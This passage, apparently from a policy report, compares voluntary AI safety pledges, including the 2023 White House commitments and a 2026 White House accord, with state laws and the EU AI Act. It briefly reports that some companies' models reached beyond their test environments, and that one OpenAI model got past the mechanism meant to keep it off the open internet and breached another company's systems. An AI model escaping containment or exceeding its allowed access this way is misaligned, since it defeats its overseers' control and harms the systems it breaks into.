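Signatories don't show a lasting gain over time either. The index's average for all companies rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. Of the nine companies in both of the last two editions, five of the six signatories lost points, as did two of the three non-signatories. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The researchers made the test harder in 2025 and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, so the size of each fall doesn't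 mean much.

The White House commitments probably attracted companies that already behaved better than their peers, at least in the first wave, as Wang and colleagues suspected. Voluntary programs don't always attract such companies. In the American chemical industry's program, the companies that joined polluted more than their peers.

### Promises that described existing practice

Replies from two signatories give some support to FedScoop's point that companies would probably have done much of this work anyway. In December 2024, the Brennan Center asked signatories what they had done to keep the White House commitments. Amazon (2025) replied that it continued to invest in safety "in line with those commitments" and described red-teaming and watermarks for its newer models. In a reply the center published with Amazon's, Google introduced its list of actions as "building on work that we started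 back in 2014".

Google also said that after signing it joined the steering committee of the C2PA coalition, helped set up a $10 million fund for outside safety research, and extended its SynthID watermark to text and video. The White House commitment on watermarking excludes text, so Google went further than it had promised. That suggests it had its own reasons for developing the technology and might have done much of this without the commitments.

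The best reply to this objection is that even a public promise to do what a company already does gives outsiders something to check, so the company can't drop the practice as quietly. For example, Stanford HAI notes that British lawmakers cited Google's public commitments when they questioned its delay in releasing a report on Gemini 2.5.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers likewise criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Those pledges were separate from the White House commitments, but all four companies are signatories. The reviewers could document the changes because the companies had published the earlier wording, but they criticized the companies only after the changes were made.

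Companies seem to have disclosed more about how they protect model weights when they were asked specific questions and publicly scored than when they had only signed a general promise. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing relevant about protecting their weights by the end of 2024. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies disclosed such measures, and they attribute the improvement to new disclosures that companies made for the index. The two studies covered different companies and used different criteria, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

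### Who answers when outsiders ask?

Judging whether companies keep their commitments depends heavily on their willingness to answer questions. Signers of the accord on election deepfakes made eight promises, including transparency to the public, but only 12 of the 27 replied when the Brennan Center asked about their progress in December 2024.

Companies were more responsive to Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. After he wrote to them in May 2024, 85% provided some information, while fewer than half submitted an update to the accord's website. Across the three opportunities to report, companies that did so addressed about two-thirds of the eight promises on average. Warner had no power to enforce the accord, but companies had more reason to worry about annoying him than about annoying a research center.

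The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rated each promise as met, partly met or not met, and counted a promise as not met if the company said nothing about it. Companies that filed no report at all received 65.5% of the "not met" ratings, though some of them may have kept their promises without saying so. The center also accepted what companies told it without checking, so even the "met" ratings are unverified.

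Like Wang and colleagues, the Brennan Center examined only companies that had signed the pledge it was studying, so its review can't show whether the accord changed their conduct. But some of those companies had also made the White House commitments and others had not. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had made them, responded on all three occasions, as did ElevenLabs, LG AI Research and TikTok, which had not.

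### A study that could separate the two explanations

Researchers could still reconstruct some of the missing earlier evidence from archived websites, old model reports and past bug bounty rules, which show what a company had made public at a given date. They could pair signatories with similar non-signatories, such as Stability AI with Midjourney, and grade them each year from mid-2022 to mid-2025 on Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators.

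If signing had an effect, the signatories should have improved more than their counterparts after their signing dates, but not before. The team should also grade a few practices that nobody promised, such as disclosing training data. If signatories improved more on those too, general growth would explain the difference better than the commitments would.

Even a careful study would have trouble isolating the effect of the White House list, because Biden's executive order and the Seoul commitments both followed within a year of the first signatures. Non-signatories may also have copied the practices on the list, which would make signing look less effective than it was. With at most sixteen signatories and imprecise grades, the study could detect only a large effect.

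Records of the White House's invitations would let researchers compare all the invited companies, whether or not they signed, with similar companies that were not invited. That would remove the companies' own decisions about signing from the comparison, though officials might still have invited the more careful companies.

A government planning a new pledge could avoid both problems by randomizing when it invites companies. For example, it could invite a random half of sixty eligible companies in the first year and the rest a year later, and have the same graders assess all sixty before each round of invitations. This wouldn't work well for the largest developers, because there are too few of them and any government would want their signatures right away. It could work for the many smaller companies that build or adapt AI models.

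## Who is covered when a law or a new accord replaces the signed list?

The newer arrangements cover a different set of companies from Biden's list. xAI never made the Biden commitments, but it has signed a new White House accord, meets the size tests in California's and New York's AI laws, and must follow the European Union's AI Act. Apple made the commitments but has not signed the accord and probably doesn't meet the two states' size tests. The EU law is the only one that almost certainly applies to Apple. The American arrangements still don't cover most Chinese developers.

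### What the signatories said after the 2024 election

After an election, it may not be clear who is responsible for a list made under the previous administration. Trump's White House did not cancel the commitments, but it had no stake in them. In late 2024, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only three gave anything close to a yes.

| Response | Companies |
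| --- | --- |
| Would keep the commitments, or had not changed position | Inflection, Nvidia, Scale AI |
| General statement about AI policy or safety | Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Salesforce |
| Declined to comment | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| No reply reported | Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Google, Meta, Palantir, Stability AI |

OpenAI, Amazon and Salesforce avoided the question with general statements. OpenAI said it would work with the Trump administration as it had with Biden's, and pointed to two posts in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, congratulated Trump and stressed the importance of American leadership in AI. Amazon promised "continued collaboration with policymakers". Salesforce said it would keep creating guardrails with partners around the world, although it had published a progress update only that fall.

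These replies are a poor guide to what companies do. Inflection and Scale AI gave the clearest assurances but scored among the lowest when Wang and colleagues graded the signatories. Anthropic and Microsoft would not comment and were among the six highest. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told FedScoop that companies were unlikely to stop investing in most of these areas even if the commitments disappeared. The election did remove the reason to report on them. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings expected less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest, and thought it "safe to say" that Trump would not honor the commitments in full.

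### The accord of September 2026

By 2026 the Trump administration was arranging voluntary commitments of its own. In June Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, apparently in reaction to their cybersecurity risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the rules and that smaller labs were unhappy. A small developer that hasn't seen the rules can't choose to follow them, as it could with a public pledge it hadn't signed.

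On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Unlike the Biden commitments, the one-page text started with a company. The week before the signing, Mark Zuckerberg sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the accord to that conversation.

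Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, and sent a draft to other executives. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, adds that Huang gathered support among the guests before a White House lunch on the 29th. Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, though two said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but Politico had five sources and the two news organizations agree on the main points.

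Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in detail:

1. Internal controls track what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
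2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third and fourth layers fill a gap in the Biden commitments, which had no auditor and gave no role to company boards. The emphasis on hacking reflects disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that models had reached beyond their test environments. But the accord is much narrower in subject, and omits the earlier promises on watermarks, bias and privacy. None of its four layers requires a report to the public, so the public might never hear of serious faults that an auditor finds.

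Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six signers had already adopted several of the practices. She adds that such safeguards don't always hold, since an OpenAI model bypassed the mechanism meant to keep it off the open internet before it breached the AI company Hugging Face. Engadget's *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk* quotes a critic who told the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and Trump called it "morally binding".

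### Who signed in 2026, and who only came to lunch

Huang signed for Nvidia, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* also names several guests who did not sign, including Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella.

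| Company | White House commitments, 2023–24 | White House accord, 2026 | At the September 2026 lunch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| xAI | Not signed | Signed | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir | Signed | Not signed | Yes |
| Apple | Signed | Not signed | No |
| Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Signed | Not signed | Not among the guests named |
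| AMD | Not signed | Not signed | Yes |

Eleven of the sixteen earlier signatories did not sign the accord, but it covers the leading developers slightly better. Of the ten developers with the best models in Epoch's September 2026 data, five signed the accord and four made the Biden commitments. The additional company is xAI. The eleven include Microsoft and Amazon, two large cloud providers that matter more for the security of other companies' models than for the models they develop themselves.

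The guest list is better evidence than anything available for 2023, because it separates companies that attended from companies that may never have heard about the pledge. It still doesn't prove that Microsoft or Amazon refused. The accounts don't establish who received Zuckerberg's draft, and a company that mostly runs other developers' models might not consider itself one of the frontier companies the accord is aimed at. Amazon does not appear to have explained its decision.

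Microsoft has said more, but it has not quite explained why it stayed off the list. Its president, Brad Smith, told the BBC that he welcomed the accord, according to Dnews' *Το γάλα υπόκειται σε περισσότερους κανόνες ασφαλείας από ό,τι η ΤΝ*, a Greek report on the interview. He also wanted legal duties under which companies would have to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems and independent government evaluators would examine new models. Leong's (2026) *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI* reported that Nadella likewise considers self-regulation insufficient. Someone with those views might reject the accord as too weak or sign it as a first step. Microsoft had not withdrawn from federal oversight, since the May testing agreements with CAISI cover both it and xAI.

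Apple was not at the lunch, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*, a roundup of news about the largest technology companies. Nobody seems to have said whether the White House invited it. A list of frontier developers could plausibly leave Apple out, since its most capable models now depend on a collaboration with Google. The same reasoning would have left Apple off the 2024 list too, so the two administrations probably wanted their lists for different purposes.

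No new company had visibly joined by early December. On December 3 the White House said officials had met with the signers to discuss carrying out the accord, and it named the same six companies, with xAI listed as SpaceX, which had absorbed it (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) had called Huang Nvidia's former chief executive in mid-November, but Nvidia still took part, so the change of chief executive did not take it off the list.

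The December meeting also produced dates, which the original accord lacked and the Biden commitments never had:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and "aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

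Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company names an auditor by New Year. The accord has no penalty for missing a deadline, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could perhaps treat that as a broken promise. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the task force that Trump created in October, and the agency was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

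Signing could also create an antitrust risk that a company acting alone would avoid. Crowell & Moring warns that this risk could come from the regular meetings the six agreed to hold to set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development. With more signatories, the meetings would be easier to present as open standard-setting, but they would also include more competitors.

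The accord has no foreign signers. The administration has instead dealt with other countries through their governments, as Biden's did. In November the United States and nine partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on AI supply chains. VOA says it covers sensitive technology, including theft and smuggling, and critical infrastructure such as ports and energy. Neither subject includes how developers test their models. The United States and China had also discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating by mid-November. Neither the declaration nor the channel commits Moonshot or DeepSeek to anything.

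### State laws that count computing power and revenue

A law can cover a company even if it was never invited to sign and would have refused. Lawmakers must define which companies are covered, and California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines two categories. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

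The computing total includes the first training run, later fine-tuning and other major changes. A company that uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and another 0.3 × 10²⁶ to improve it has used 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total, so it is a frontier developer even though neither stage would have qualified by itself. If its revenue is $100 million, it must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its revenue is $1 billion, it must also publish and follow a safety framework, and it faces civil penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

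New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, ended up with similar tests after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the bill that legislators had passed in June 2025. The earlier version set a threshold of $100 million in computing spending. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. Illinois went further on oversight with SB 315, which Crowell & Moring singles out for requiring safety audits, while most of the new state laws concentrate on transparency plans and incident reports. In October 2026, California passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, which could help settle who counts as the "independent" auditor in the White House accord.

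xAI meets both parts of California's test easily. By Epoch's estimate, Grok-3 alone took more than four times the limit to train, and xAI's revenue now counts together with SpaceX's. Its own stance on voluntary pledges makes no difference. Its revision of its safety framework just before the law took effect suggests that it drew the same conclusion.

Apple, by contrast, has revenue hundreds of times the limit, but none of its models appeared in Epoch's 2025 count of systems trained at a tenth of California's computing threshold. Its newer models are harder to classify because Apple built them with Google. California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the company itself has used or plans to use. On a plain reading, a training run that Google paid for and carried out makes Google a frontier developer, and Apple isn't one unless its own share of the computing, which it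 doesn't publish, passes 10²⁶ operations.

The New York bill of June 2025 would also have covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Distillation can give a company much of a large model's ability without repeating its training run. California's numerical test does not account for this, so a company could build a highly capable product from someone else's frontier model without becoming a frontier developer.

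Foreign developers can fall outside the test for a similar reason. The state laws don't exempt companies based abroad, and Alibaba's revenue is far over the limit. But Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which nearly matches GPT-5 on Epoch's index, was trained with less than a tenth of the computing power in California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5 is also below that threshold, though OpenAI may have passed it with another model. A threshold based on computing power misses developers that reach the same ability while staying below it.

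The estimates come from outsiders, too. A state attorney general who suspected that a foreign company had passed the limit would need the company's training records to prove it. The penalties are also weakest against a company with few assets or customers in the United States. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the definitions every year, which may help with the first problem if legislators follow the advice.

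The revenue test excludes small companies so that a startup doesn't need a large compliance staff. As a result, a new lab with a very powerful model and few customers has fewer obligations than an established one. xAI would have been in that position in 2024. Midjourney and Character.AI may fall outside both tests. They weren't on the Biden list either, but in principle a White House official could have added them with a phone call.

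How long the state tests will last is uncertain. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and Congress has been considering the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said after the September lunch that Congress would eventually need to legislate. The accord's signers agree only that it may make sense to turn its measures into law over time.

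### The EU's mix of law and signatures

The EU's AI Act covers every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The compute threshold is a thousandth of California's. Since August 2025, providers have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though the documentation duties are lighter for many open-source models.

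The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can place a model below the threshold in this group because of its abilities or its reach. That power is useful for models like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Epoch estimates to be only 3% short of the threshold, well within the likely error.

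Signing the EU's code of practice changes only how a company proves that it complies with the law. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signers follow the code, so they have less uncertainty about what regulators will accept. A company that refuses to sign still has the same legal duties, whereas the White House commitments placed no duties on companies that refused them.

The first published list, from August 2025, had about two dozen full signers. Seven were also White House signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list also included Mistral, the German developer Aleph Alpha, and ServiceNow and Writer, two American companies that had never made the White House commitments. Many of the rest were small European businesses. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

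Meta was the most prominent company to refuse to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Apple was not on the list either, but it does not seem to have announced a refusal or given a reason.

| Developer | White House accord, 2026 | California's computing and revenue tests | EU AI Act | EU code, August 2025 |
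| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple | Not signed | Probably outside | Almost certainly covered | Not signed |
| xAI | Signed | Inside | Covered, with systemic-risk duties | One of three chapters |
| Meta | Signed | Probably inside | Covered | Refused |
| Microsoft | Not signed | Depends on unpublished training figures | Covered | Signed |
| Mistral | Not signed | Probably outside | Covered | Signed |
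| DeepSeek | Not signed | Outside, on Epoch's estimate for its V4 Pro model | Covered where it offers models in the EU | Not signed |

Meta and Microsoft made opposite choices. Meta's chief executive drafted an American accord with no penalties, and Meta rejected a European code attached to a law with fines. Microsoft signed the European code but not the American accord, and its leaders have asked for binding rules. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but the contrast suggests that companies consider the consequences of signing as well as the text. Meta may, however, have rejected the European code only because it found the copyright and documentation terms too demanding.

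Apple's position is clearer in Europe than in the United States. It trained its first Apple Intelligence models itself and offers them to European customers, so it is a provider under the EU's AI Act. For the models it built with Google, its status depends on who did what. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the changes take more than a third of the computing power used for the original. If the changes take far less than that, most of the duties for the underlying model could stay with its original developer, though Apple sells the new models under its own name.

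A developer can avoid the EU's rules by not offering a model in Europe and keeping it out of products sold there, but European users then lose access and no one elsewhere becomes safer. The law also does little about a model that a lab keeps only for its own research, and the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 happened during testing, before or apart from any sale. California asks large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The White House accord applies to training as well as deployment, so it covers the stage when those incidents happened, but only at six companies.
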